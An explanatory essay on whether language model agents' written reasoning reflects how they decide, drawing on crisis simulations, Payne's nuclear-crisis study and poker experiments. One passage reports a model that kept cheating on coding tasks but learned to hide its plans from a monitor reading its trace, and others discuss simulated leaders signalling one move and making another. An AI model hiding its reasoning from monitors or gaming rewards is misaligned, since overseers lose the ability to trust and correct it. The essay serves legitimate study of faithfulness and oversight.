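# The written reasoning of language model agents as evidence of how they decide

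## What agents write before they act, and what it might show

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to take actions over several steps. The actions can be real, such as searching a database, editing code or sending an email, or they can be moves in a simulation, such as the orders of an imaginary head of state. Before they act, most agents write a passage that goes over the situation and the options. Researchers, developers and policy analysts quote these passages to explain why an agent did what it did.

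*Reasoning text* is any passage in which an agent sets out considerations that bear on its decision. How much of the agent's action it explains depends on how the agent produced the text and how the action came about, and a reader can't see either in the passage.

### One turn of a border crisis

Suppose that a river divides two imaginary states, Corland and Vesk, and that a language model agent plays the president of each. In the fourth turn Corland's agent receives a briefing. Vesk has moved two brigades to the river and calls the movement an exercise. The brigades have brought bridging equipment. Corland's army chief recommends reinforcing the border. The agent may lodge a protest, propose talks, reinforce the border or strike the brigades. It writes:

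> Vesk describes the movement as an exercise, but an exercise would not need bridging equipment. A protest alone would look weak, and a strike would start the war we want to avoid. Moving our reserve brigade to the river makes a crossing more dangerous for Vesk and leaves room for talks. Decision: reinforce the border.

The agent then submits the order "reinforce border" on a separate line. The simulation delays troop movements at random, and the brigade gets only halfway.

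One such decision step is a *turn*. A complete play-through, from the first briefing to the end of the crisis, is a *run*, and the full record of a run is its *transcript*. The turn also contains three separate things: the *stated decision*, which is in the last sentence of the passage; the *chosen action*, which is the submitted order; and the *executed action*, which is the half-finished troop movement. These often agree, but an agent can announce talks and submit a strike, and a simulation can turn a cautious order into a reckless event.

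### How the text and the action come about

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far (the instructions, the briefing and its own output) to compute a probability for each possible next token, adds one token, and repeats. It produces the order "reinforce border" by the same process as the passage before it. That passage is part of the model's input when it writes the order, so the words about bridging equipment can affect what it orders.

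Written reasoning can help a model reach its answer. A model performs a fixed number of computing steps for each token, which limits what it can work out before producing the next one. It can get past this limit by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, describes the generated text as a kind of external memory. Researchers have also found components inside models that attend to "Step 4" to produce "Step 5".

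However, the briefing is also still part of the input. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish two routes from the prompt ($P$) to the answer ($A$). Along $P \to C \to A$, information from the prompt reaches the answer through the reasoning text ($C$). Along $P \to A$, it reaches the answer without passing through the text. In Corland's case, the army chief's recommendation might tip the order towards reinforcement by the direct route while the passage is about bridges.

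*Opening the Black Box* describes work in which a model tried to answer a question directly while also following the written steps, and the two attempts merged in its later layers. A single sequence of written steps can hardly record several computations running in parallel. The benefit of writing also does not always come from the words. On some tasks, models improve when they print only a row of dots, apparently because each extra token brings another round of computation.

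Experiments on agents and reasoning models give examples of each possibility. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), experimenters transplanted reasoning from other decisions and the actions followed it, so text can steer an action. Yet Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could usually predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call a tool before it had written any reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that answers often settle well before the reasoning ends, but in *Why2Speak* (2026) the decisions became readable only at the end of the reasoning. The timing evidently varies with the model and the task, so an analyst cannot assume it for a new case.

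Readers should be more cautious about treating written reasoning as evidence of how a model decides in crisis simulations than in mathematical proofs. When a problem is too hard to solve in one go, the written steps are probably part of the solution, and some researchers defend reasoning text as evidence on that ground. But *Opening the Black Box* reports that step-by-step writing helps mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and much less elsewhere. Picking one of four options after a short briefing looks more like the tasks where it helps less. A model may well be able to choose without writing out its reasoning, so it is unclear whether the reasoning contributed to the choice.

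### Four kinds of reasoning text

The Corland passage could have got into the transcript in several ways, and they differ in what the passage could have influenced.

A *prompted rationale* is a passage that an agent writes because the simulation's instructions told it to assess the situation before choosing. Payne (2026) collected such rationales in *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of simulated nuclear crises. Payne calls some of the models' remarks about their adversaries "unprompted", which may accurately describe their content, but the study required the models to write an assessment before every move. A prompted rationale comes before the action, so it could influence what the agent does. But an agent told to give reasons will give them whether or not they affected its decision, and the instruction itself can change the decision.

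A *reasoning trace* needs no such instruction. Developers have trained some models, including DeepSeek-R1, to produce a long stretch of working before the answer. People usually call this the model's chain of thought, though many papers also use that phrase for prompted rationales. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, a study of poker-playing agents, notes that DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its trace in a field separate from the answer, so a log of answers alone would omit it. An agent built on such a model can produce both kinds of text in one turn, first the trace and then the rationale the simulation requires. If the agent has already settled on reinforcement in the trace, the rationale comes too late to have shaped that choice and is closer to a write-up of it, even though it still precedes the order.

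Some providers withhold the trace and show a shortened version, called a *reasoning summary*. If the summary of Corland's turn leaves out the army chief, an analyst cannot tell from the summary whether the trace left him out too. The agent's action also cannot have depended on the summary's wording, because the model had the trace in its input, not the summary.

The last kind is the *after-the-fact explanation*, which the agent gives once the decision is made, as when a researcher asks Corland's agent in the fifth turn why it reinforced the border in the fourth. An answer written then cannot have influenced the order. It can still be correct, but there is no particular reason to expect that. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from earlier research in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, the model relied partly on something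 like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model generates an explanation by the same process as any other output, with no access to information about how it reached the output it is explaining. The explanation is a prediction, based on the transcript, of what a good explanation would look like. An outsider with the same transcript could attempt the same prediction, though people tend to assume that an agent is the best authority on its own decision.

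### Faithfulness, plausibility and completeness

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which reasoning text reports what actually produced the decision. *Plausibility* is how convincing the text is to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made this distinction for explanations of language systems in general in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed it. Even experts who rate the quality of explanations are rating their plausibility. *Completeness* is whether the text mentions every influence that mattered to the decision.

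Corland's turn shows how a plausible explanation can be incomplete or unfaithful. Suppose first that the bridging equipment, the fear of starting a war and the army chief's recommendation all moved the agent towards reinforcement. The passage is then faithful but incomplete, because it never mentions the army chief. Now suppose that the agent would have followed the army chief whatever Vesk had brought to the river, and that the sentence about bridges made no difference. The passage is then just as plausible, but unfaithful. Because the text is the same in both cases, rereading it can't settle which one is true. That takes a test, such as running the turn again without the army chief.

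Researchers disagree about whether "faithful but incomplete" is a coherent description. Barez and colleagues say a faithful text must meet four conditions: the steps matter to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on them, the reasoning is sound, and the account is complete. A complete account need only include the critical causes, not every internal computation, but the first version of Corland's passage still fails their test. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out is different from giving a false reason, and that any prose account of a computation spread across a whole network must leave things out. They also found that text which never mentions a planted hint can still carry part of the hint's effect. The army chief's advice might work this way, by making the agent more likely to write that a protest "would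 look weak", which then makes reinforcement more likely.

Separate terms are more useful to an analyst because incomplete text and text whose stated reasons played no part in the decision call for different responses. The first is usable once someone has found the missing influence, but the second is not evidence of the agent's reasons. Soundness is also better kept separate, because Barez and colleagues grant that a model can reason badly, and a faithful report of that reasoning would include its flaws.

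Jia and colleagues turn the same ideas into formulas. A text is *sufficient* if someone who has it is left with little uncertainty about the answer, meaning that the entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low. It is *complete* if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer beyond what the text gives, so that $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. It is *necessary* if changing the text changes the answer, which nobody can establish from a transcript alone. The formula for completeness captures less than the everyday idea. Because $I(P; A \mid C)$ can never exceed $H(A \mid C)$, any sufficient text also counts as complete. If an agent reliably does what it announces, a text that ends "Decision: reinforce the border" is therefore complete whether or not it mentions the army chief. The formula does catch the failure that most concerns Jia and colleagues, in which a hint changes the answer but barely changes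 the text.

Faithfulness can be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expected perfectly faithful explanations to remain unattainable and asked for a graded measure that could show when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, perhaps for some tasks and not for others.

Models produce plausible explanations by default. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) traced this to training, and suggested that training on human preferences could work against faithful explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. Some specialists also trust this text. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and about 22 percent were classified as basing a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text is a true account of the model's computation.

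People also give unreliable reasons for their decisions, and we still interview ministers. But Barez and colleagues point out that investigators in critical fields can check human testimony against documents and other evidence, while readers of reasoning text often don't check it against anything. They add that training can teach a model, by accident or design, to keep an objective out of its text, and that researchers are allowed to examine a model's internals in ways nobody is allowed to examine a person's. The last point helps only those with access to the internals, but the first applies to anyone with a transcript and is a reason to check the text rather than ignore it.

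### Three policy uses and a very long record

How faithful an agent's written reasoning needs to be depends on what it is used for. Policy work has three main uses for it, and a study can easily shift from one to another. Payne's introduction touches on all three.

The first is *simulating human decision-makers*, where the agent stands in for a president or a general and the analyst hopes to learn how people would behave. Even perfectly faithful reasoning would show only how the agent decides. If bridging equipment did influence Corland's agent, someone would still have to show that it would influence a president in the same way.

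When *advising or acting for officials*, the agent either recommends a course of action or takes it. As Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, an adviser's text can be useful without being faithful. An official can still weigh it as an argument, for example by judging whether the bridging equipment is suspicious. This defence is weaker when the agent acts by itself, because officials then need to predict what it will do next time, and reasons that played no part in this decision are a poor guide to that.

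The third use is *studying how AI systems behave*, for instance whether they escalate or deceive, and why. Faithfulness matters most directly here because the agent's actual reasons are being studied. An agent's actions can be enough to support a claim about what it did, but a claim that it acted in order to deceive needs the written reasoning or stronger evidence.

The volume of writing also makes all three uses harder. Payne's simulations produced about 780,000 words over 21 games and 329 turns, or roughly 2,400 words a turn. Reading it all at 250 words a minute would take 52 hours. Few officials will do that, and most will instead see a handful of quotations, a summary or a table of decisions. Whoever selects this material can easily choose a vivid but untypical passage.

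## Recording the reasoning so that it can be tested

An analyst who doubts a quoted passage can rerun the turn, change the briefing, edit the reasoning or compare it with the order that followed. All of these checks need material saved during the run, and some of it exists only if the designers asked the agent for it. Two crisis simulations, from 2024 and 2026, handled this quite differently.

### Reasons before the action

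In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set up eight agents, each running an imaginary nation named after a colour. In each run, the same model powered all eight agents. The researchers tried five models, all now several generations old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful output. Each run covered 14 turns of one day each and began in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack.

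Every turn, an agent received descriptions of all the nations, the past actions it was allowed to know about, and recent changes in figures such as military capacity. It answered in JSON, a text format made of labelled fields. It first wrote its private reasoning, in under 250 words, and then listed its actions, chosen from 27 options ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. It could take up to three actions a turn and send any number of messages. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 then summarized the consequences, and the agents read this summary on the next turn.

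Rivera and colleagues put the reasoning before the actions because they wanted the models to think strategically before acting and wanted text to study. This order also allows a text intervention, in which an analyst deletes a sentence from the reasoning, lets the model continue from there and checks whether it picks the same actions. If the actions had come first, the reasoning would have been an after-the-fact explanation. Software that loads JSON into a table can lose the order of the fields, so the raw output is worth keeping.

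An analyst can run some of the turns without the reasoning field to find out whether asking for reasons changed the actions. This comparison is needed because a result from agents that had to explain themselves may not hold for agents that just act.

The single block of free text in this design also makes it hard to match reasoning to actions. An agent that forms an alliance, imposes sanctions and builds up its army in one turn writes one passage for all three, and a reader has to guess which sentence goes with which action.

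### Reflection, forecast and decision

Payne's 2026 study of nuclear crises divided the models' text into parts. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Nine of the 21 games had only a general limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline between turn 12 and turn 20. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each option had a score between −95 and 1000, but the models saw only the option's name and description.

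Each turn had three phases. During *reflection*, the model judged how far it could trust its opponent and how good each side was at reading the other. In the *forecast*, it named the option it expected the opponent to choose, stated its confidence, and rated the risk of miscalculation. In the *decision*, it chose a public signal, which declared what it intended to do, and a private action, which could be different. The simulation passed the full text of each phase on to the next and recorded 90 fields a turn.

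A forecast in its own field is much easier to check than a remark in the middle of a paragraph. If Corland's agent writes that Vesk "may well back down", two readers can disagree about whether the forecast was right. Payne's models had to name an option, so Payne could measure how far off they were. Claude missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2 by 97 and Gemini by 149. Separate phases also allow a cleaner text intervention, because an analyst can replace only the forecast and run the decision phase again.

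*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), King's College London's summary, goes too far in saying that the phases "made AI decision-making processes visible". Payne argues that the model can't see its decision in advance because it has to write the reasoning first. This is true of the written decision, but a particular action may already be likely while the model writes its reflection. Similarly, Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict tool calls before any reasoning appeared.

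The order within the decision phase also matters. Payne's description lists the action first, then a "consistency statement" relating it to the forecast, and then the private rationale. If the models wrote them in that order, the consistency statement and rationale are after-the-fact explanations, while the reflection and forecast came before the action. Quotations from different parts of the same turn would then be different kinds of evidence.

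Labelled fields also supply wording that the agent may repeat. The instructions for the consistency statement required a model that matched or exceeded its opponent's expected move to explain its "risk acceptance given the stakes". In *Shall we play a game?*, an essay about the study, Payne (2026) quotes GPT-5.2 as writing, "The risk acceptance is high but rational under existential stakes". The model may well have weighed the risk, but a count of how often models mention accepting it would partly measure how often they followed the instructions.

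### When the signal and the action differ

Payne counted a signal as matching the action when the two were within 50 points of each other on the ladder. The table gives the share of each model's decisions that matched, and the share that went at least 50 points above or below the signal.

| Model | Matched | Action above signal | Action below signal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
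| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The signal is a message to the opponent, so these rates do not measure unfaithful reasoning. Suppose Corland publicly promises talks, writes privately that the promise will buy time for a strike, and then strikes. Corland has deceived Vesk, but its private reasoning may be faithful. Payne quotes a similar case, in which Claude wrote that its opponent probably expected continued restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit this mistake. To look for unfaithfulness, an analyst would have to compare the action with the private text. Even a match would not be enough to show that the reasoning is faithful, because an agent can act as it said it would and still give false reasons for doing so.

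Some of the gaps may not be deception either, because the model may have changed its mind between writing the signal and choosing the action. Payne's appendix also describes the signals in two ways, which leaves it unclear what an opponent could have been deceived about. In one description, the signals are communication within the turn, before the opponent knows the action. In the other, neither side sees the other's signal until the next turn, when it appears next to the action. A false signal then couldn't mislead the opponent about the current move, though it could still affect what the opponent expected later. An analyst needs the prompt to judge what the model intended, because that depends partly on when the model thought the opponent would read the signal.

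The 50-point rule is also looser for conventional options, which are close together on the ladder, than for nuclear ones, which are far apart. A model could signal a formal protest (3 points), send troops across the border (50 points) and still count as having matched. Between most neighbouring nuclear options, a single step breaks the match. Payne reports that Claude matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels, 27 percent at middle levels and 40 percent at high levels, and interprets this as building trust when little is at stake in order to exploit it later. That may be partly right, but if these figures use the same 50-point rule, some of the contrast comes from the spacing of the ladder. Anyone who has the names of the options as well as the scores could count exact matches instead.

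### Turn 19 of the Regime Survival game

In one game, GPT-5.2 played Gemini in a 20-turn scenario called Regime Survival. The briefing told each leader that defeat would end the country's political system. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat (350) but ordered a large conventional operation (80). For turn 19, the study lists a signal of 725 and an action of 1000.

On the ladder, 725 is an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign", which means several tactical nuclear strikes and a threat of strategic ones to follow. The top option, 1000, is an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. GPT-5.2's rationale described several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets". Next to an action of 1000, that looks like either a lie or a delusion. One of the study's footnotes supports this reading. According to it, GPT-5.2 chose 1000 while describing it as controlled and limited.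 A second footnote, about Gemini's failure to predict the attack, also has GPT-5.2 choosing 1000.

According to the main text, however, GPT-5.2 chose 725, and the simulation's accident rule raised the action to 1000. This rule gave any action at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 percent chance of going one to three steps further than the model had ordered.

The other evidence favours the main text. The steps above 725 are 850, 950 and 1000, so an accident could only just reach the top. GPT-5.2's rationale closely fits the definition of 725 and doesn't fit the definition of 1000 at all. Payne also writes in the essay that strategic strikes happened a couple of times by accident and only once by choice, and the study attributes the deliberate one to Gemini. The simulation recorded accidents in its data fields. If the released data include the entry for this turn, showing the submitted order and the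 accident side by side, that entry would be better evidence than either the prose or the footnotes.

The confusion also affects the study's conclusions. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Payne says GPT "proved willing to reach 1000" shortly before explaining that it did so by accident both times. The post adds that the game ended immediately in both cases, so GPT-5.2 never had a turn to respond.

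With 725 as the chosen action, GPT-5.2 did what it had signalled, so the size of the final strike is not evidence that its signal on that turn was deceptive. Its description of the strike also matches its order, which removes the apparent contradiction between its words and its choice. It still ordered several nuclear strikes, and the reasons it gave may or may not be the real ones.

An analyst should therefore compare an agent's reasons with the action it chose, not the one that was executed. The executed action matters for other questions, such as how much damage followed or what the opponent reacted to a turn later. A log needs separate fields for the signal, the chosen action, any accident and the executed action, because nobody can reliably work out the chosen action from the executed one.

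The same mistake can distort statistics. Payne counted 46 accidents in 329 turns, or about 7 percent of the two sides' 658 decisions. Most accidents at the nuclear level move an action by more than 50 points. If the match rates in the table use executed actions, as the listing for turn 19 does, some of the gaps between signal and action are due to accidents.

The accident rule also links text to outcome independently of the model's choices. The chance of an accident was 5 percent if the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, 10 percent if medium and 15 percent if high. An analyst who compared these ratings with executed actions would find that models that rated the risk as high ended up escalating further, partly because the rule gave them a higher chance of an accident.

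### The model's own trace

Both studies collected prompted rationales. Whether a researcher can also save a model's reasoning trace depends on the provider.

At the end of 2025, shortly before Payne's study appeared, OpenAI was withholding the traces of its reasoning models and offering developers a summary instead. Anthropic had returned the full trace for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but for Claude Sonnet 4 it returned only a summary, and only when the developer had switched on extended thinking. Google offered summaries for its Gemini models. DeepSeek returned the full trace, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can also save its full trace. An ordinary outside researcher could therefore have obtained at best a summary for each of Payne's three models.

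These arrangements vary between models, so the log should state what the provider returned and which settings the researcher used. An empty trace field could mean that the model produced no trace, that the provider withheld it or that the researcher didn't request it. A summary should be labelled as one so that nobody later mistakes it for the trace.

Even a complete trace may reflect what the developer rewarded in training. If the rewards depend only on the final answer, the model has no direct incentive to make its trace look good. If they also depend on the wording of the trace, it can learn to write what scores well. DeepSeek's technical report on R1, published in January 2025, described a reward for keeping the trace in one language, because the model had been mixing languages. It also said the developers had judged the whole response, including the trace, for harmlessness.

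In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that they had penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat on coding tasks in its trace. The model kept cheating but learned to leave the plans out of the trace. The researchers advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind directly on traces.

If a developer had trained a model in this way to avoid writing about civilian deaths, a trace that didn't mention civilians would be poor evidence that the model ignored them when deciding. Prompted rationales have a similar problem, since developers routinely train models on the text that users see. Payne suspects that training on human preferences explains GPT-5.2's restraint, including its repeated concern to avoid population centres, but concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. The training might equally have changed how the model writes about a strike without changing which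 strike it picks.

A run's record is more useful if it includes a dated statement about how the model was trained, or a note that there isn't one. A developer's general statement about its methods does not establish how it trained a later model.

### Repeat runs and exact inputs

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same briefing can lead to different actions. Rivera and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness, to 1.0 for every model except Llama-2-Chat, where it was 0.5. They also limited each choice to the most probable tokens that together made up 90 percent of the probability. Without a record of these settings, a later researcher who gets different actions can't tell whether the model or the sampling has changed.

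Randomness also limits what an input test can find. Suppose that Corland's agent reinforces the border in four runs out of five with the army chief's advice and in two out of five without it. A difference at least that large would occur about half the time even if the advice had no effect. If the agent instead reinforced the border in 16 runs out of 20 with the advice and 8 out of 20 without it, that probability would be about 2 percent. Both figures come from Fisher's exact test, a standard way of comparing small counts.

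Replaying whole games to get such numbers takes a lot of computation, and the games diverge after a few turns, so that by turn 19 no two agents face the same situation. Saving the complete input to each turn is better because it lets an analyst rerun that turn as often as necessary. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions on every finding. GPT-5.2 played Regime Survival only twice, so the study can show that it once chose 725 on turn 19, but not whether it would do so nine times in ten or one time in fifty. A hundred reruns of that turn would give a fair estimate.

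The complete input means everything the model received, including the system prompt, the history and any text carried over from earlier phases. Payne reports that "window of opportunity" reasoning appeared in every game about a rising power challenging a declining one, and counts this as support for a theory of why such powers fight. But in one of these games Claude wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Those words aren't in the scenario text printed in the study's appendix. They may come from another part of the prompt, or Claude may have made them up. If they were in the prompt, Claude was repeating what it had been given, which is much weaker support for the theory.

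Releasing the code helps with questions like this because it shows how the program builds a prompt. Rivera and colleagues published their code and simulation data. The newsletter article *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* describes a public repository for Payne's study, with six configuration files for the leaders, forces and intelligence assessments, and a separate file for the prompts and scenarios. But the prompt the model received on turn 19 also depends on the previous eighteen turns, so readers need a log to see it.

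Model names need the same care. Payne's list includes "claude-sonnet-4-20250514", a dated version, and "gemini-3-flash-preview", a preview release, but gives only "gpt-5.2" for OpenAI's model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) distinguishes GPT-5.2 Instant from GPT-5.2 Thinking, and the short name matches neither label. Someone trying to repeat the study would need to know which one played and how much reasoning the researcher had asked it to do.

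Even with a model's exact name, researchers can't rerun it after the provider withdraws it unless they have its weights. Of the five models that Rivera and colleagues tested, only Llama-2-Chat had weights that anyone could download, so it is the one researchers can still rerun without the provider's help.

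## Checking that the action follows from the stated reasons

The easiest test of an agent's reasoning text needs only the transcript. An analyst compares the text with the order that followed and looks for contradictions. An agent can announce one action and submit another, or it can announce an action that its own reasons don't support. Corland's agent would do the second if it wrote that only a strike would stop Vesk, then announced "reinforce the border" and gave that order.

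Wang's poker study measured these two failures separately and found that they differ a great deal in size.

### A poker table with a reference action

Wang built a simulator for Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players combine two private cards with up to five shared ones. The four players were agents running on the same model with different instructions. One only had to return an action, one had to reason step by step first, one had to play in a "tight-aggressive" style, and one had to follow a rule about odds. Wang ran 200 hands each with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner. All players started each hand with 10,000 chips, so losses did not carry over to the next.

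For each decision, the simulator worked out a reference action from two numbers. *Equity* is the player's chance of winning the pot, which the simulator estimated from 500 random simulations. *Pot odds* are the price of staying in. If the pot holds $p$ chips and it costs $c$ chips to call (to match the current bet), then

$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{c}{p + c}.$$

With $p = 15$ chips in the pot and $c = 10$ to call, the pot odds are $c/(p+c) = 10/25$, or 0.4. If there is no more betting to come, a player with equity $e$ who calls gains $ep - (1-e)c$ chips on average, which is positive exactly when $e$ is greater than the pot odds. The reference rule was therefore to fold when equity was below the pot odds, call when it was up to 0.05 above them, and raise when it was higher than that.

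The comparison shows whether calling is better than folding, but it is little help in deciding when to raise. If there is nothing to call, the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with almost any cards. Wang offers the rule as a fixed reference and doesn't claim it is optimal, so an agent that departs from it hasn't necessarily played badly. Comparing the agent's action with its own statements is more revealing.

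### Reading a decision from prose

The agents that reasoned step by step had to finish with a line such as "DECISION: raise" and then give their action in JSON for the simulator to carry out. Wang compared the decision in this line with the submitted action. Wang also tried a cruder method, which inferred the decision by searching for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call".

| Model | Mismatches by phrase search | Responses the search could read | Mismatches by tag | Responses with a readable tag |
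|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not meaningful | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

Nearly all the mismatches the phrase search found came from misreading the agents' reasoning. People and models weighing a choice mention options they go on to reject, and the search took the last phrase that matched. If Corland's agent wrote, "We should reinforce the border. If Vesk starts to cross, we should strike", and then ordered reinforcement, the search would record a decision to strike and count the order as a mismatch.

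Haiku's two figures probably come from different samples, because their confidence intervals imply about 200 decisions for the phrase search and about 1,900 for the tag. Gemini's figures are each based on a few hundred decisions and fall almost as steeply, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Haiku.

DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its trace in a separate field, which left almost no text for the phrase search. The tag was also missing from 38 percent of its responses, because the model sometimes ended its turn before writing the labelled answer, even with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Wang excluded these responses, so the 1.4 percent mismatch rate covers 1,261 of 2,036 decisions. The excluded decisions may have been harder or longer than average. A mismatch rate should always be reported with the share of decisions it covers.

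Even with full coverage, a low rate is weaker evidence than it seems. The tag comes just before the action and uses the same vocabulary, so the model can make them match simply by repeating itself. For DeepSeek, the check compares two parts of the final answer and doesn't involve the trace. The check is still worth running because it catches faults in the log and the occasional real contradiction.

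*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) found a similarly low rate of mismatches in a different game. Four agents each chose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise, the stag hunters got nothing. An agent that hunted a hare always got 3 points. In 29 of 12,600 reasoning passages (0.2 percent), an agent explicitly stated one choice and submitted the other. If a response was malformed, the experiment's software asked once more, and it excluded the round if the second attempt also failed. It never inferred an action from keywords.

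One of the 29 cases also shows that we can't tell from a mismatch whether the stated reasoning or the action is wrong. DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "the safest choice is to Hunt Stag" and then hunted the hare. The hare is the safe choice in this game, so the mistake may have been in the sentence rather than the action.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger "knowing-doing gap" in poker. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, wrote that a ten and a three were a weak hand and that folding was best, and then raised. A judge model scored how well actions matched reasoning from 0 to 2, using 20 passages per model. The averages ran from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.88 for OpenAI's o4-mini. The sample is small, and a judge reading free text may also mistake a rejected option for the decision. But Wang didn't test a model as small as Qwen2.5-3B,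 so small models may well contradict themselves more often than the ones Wang tested.

### A call that should have been a raise

To test whether the agents' decisions followed from their reasons, Wang ran Haiku for another 150 hands with a stricter format. Each agent had to write its estimated equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on four labelled lines. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

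In one logged decision, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. The threshold for raising was therefore 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. Haiku's equity was well above that, so the rule required a raise, but Haiku wrote "DECISION: call". It explained that calling was profitable and that raising wasn't justified with a hand of "marginal strength against multiple opponents".

The remark about calling is true. For example, a 10-chip call into a pot of 50 has pot odds of 0.167 and would gain 0.42 × 50 − 0.58 × 10 = 15.2 chips on average. But the rule required a raise, and Haiku had copied the rule correctly. A reader can see that the decision doesn't follow from the three lines above it without knowing the best play.

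Haiku's decisions matched the reference action 62.1 percent of the time. Wang sorted the disagreements in which all four lines were readable into three groups, and later did the same for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

| Source of the disagreement | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 cases) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 cases) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stated equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision broke the stated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
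| Close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Wang's count of broken rules came to 11.3 percent of Haiku's readable decisions and 3.1 percent of DeepSeek's. Wang points out that each case is a contradiction within the text, so it is still a contradiction even if the reference action is wrong. That is right, but the total does depend on the reference, because Wang looked for contradictions only among decisions that disagreed with it. Checking every readable decision against its stated rule would remove that dependence, and the resulting figure might also be higher.

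### Why the errors leaned towards caution

Haiku broke a rule 218 times, and all but one of these errors (99.5 percent) were on the side of caution. Haiku called, checked (stayed in without betting) or folded when the rule implied a raise. The stated equity was above the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, so few of these were near misses. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions, and concludes that cautious language overrode the rule.

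This argument is incomplete without a count of how often the rule called for each action. When the rule calls for a raise, every departure from it is cautious, because no action is bolder. If the rule called for a raise in most of the decisions, even random errors would look cautious. Some of Haiku's caution may also have been sensible poker, since the rule calls for a raise even with weak cards whenever there is no bet to call.

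Wang tested the explanation by telling some agents to apply the rule mechanically, add no caveats about the quality of the hand, and raise whenever the numbers supported it. The share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9 to 6.8 percent, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6 to 68.8 percent. Haiku could evidently follow the rule more often than it had. The test doesn't clearly show that the caveats had caused the caution, because the new instruction also demanded raises. In the logged example, the phrase "marginal strength" also comes after the decision line, so it can't have influenced the announced decision.

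Supplying the rule alone had much less effect. In the main runs, Haiku agents that received the odds rule but didn't write out their working agreed with the reference 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent for agents that received no guidance. Gemini did worse with the rule than without it. People running a crisis simulation can't assume that an agent's orders will follow from a military doctrine just because the doctrine is in its instructions.

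DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely broke the rule, but it may have been cautious earlier, when it estimated its equity. About four-fifths of its badly wrong estimates were too low. The consistency check can't detect this. If Haiku had written 0.20 instead of 0.42 in the example, its stated equity would have fallen between 0.167 and 0.217, and the same call would have followed from the rule. To notice the problem, an analyst needs an independent estimate of the facts, which is available in poker but not in most political crises.

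### Beliefs and moves in other games

Several other studies from 2026 tested whether models act on what they believe about an opponent. Their results look worse than Wang's, but most of the studies collected the belief and the action separately. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small card and board games. After each move, a separate query asked the model what it thought the opponent was hiding. The researchers then calculated which moves would have been best if that belief were true.

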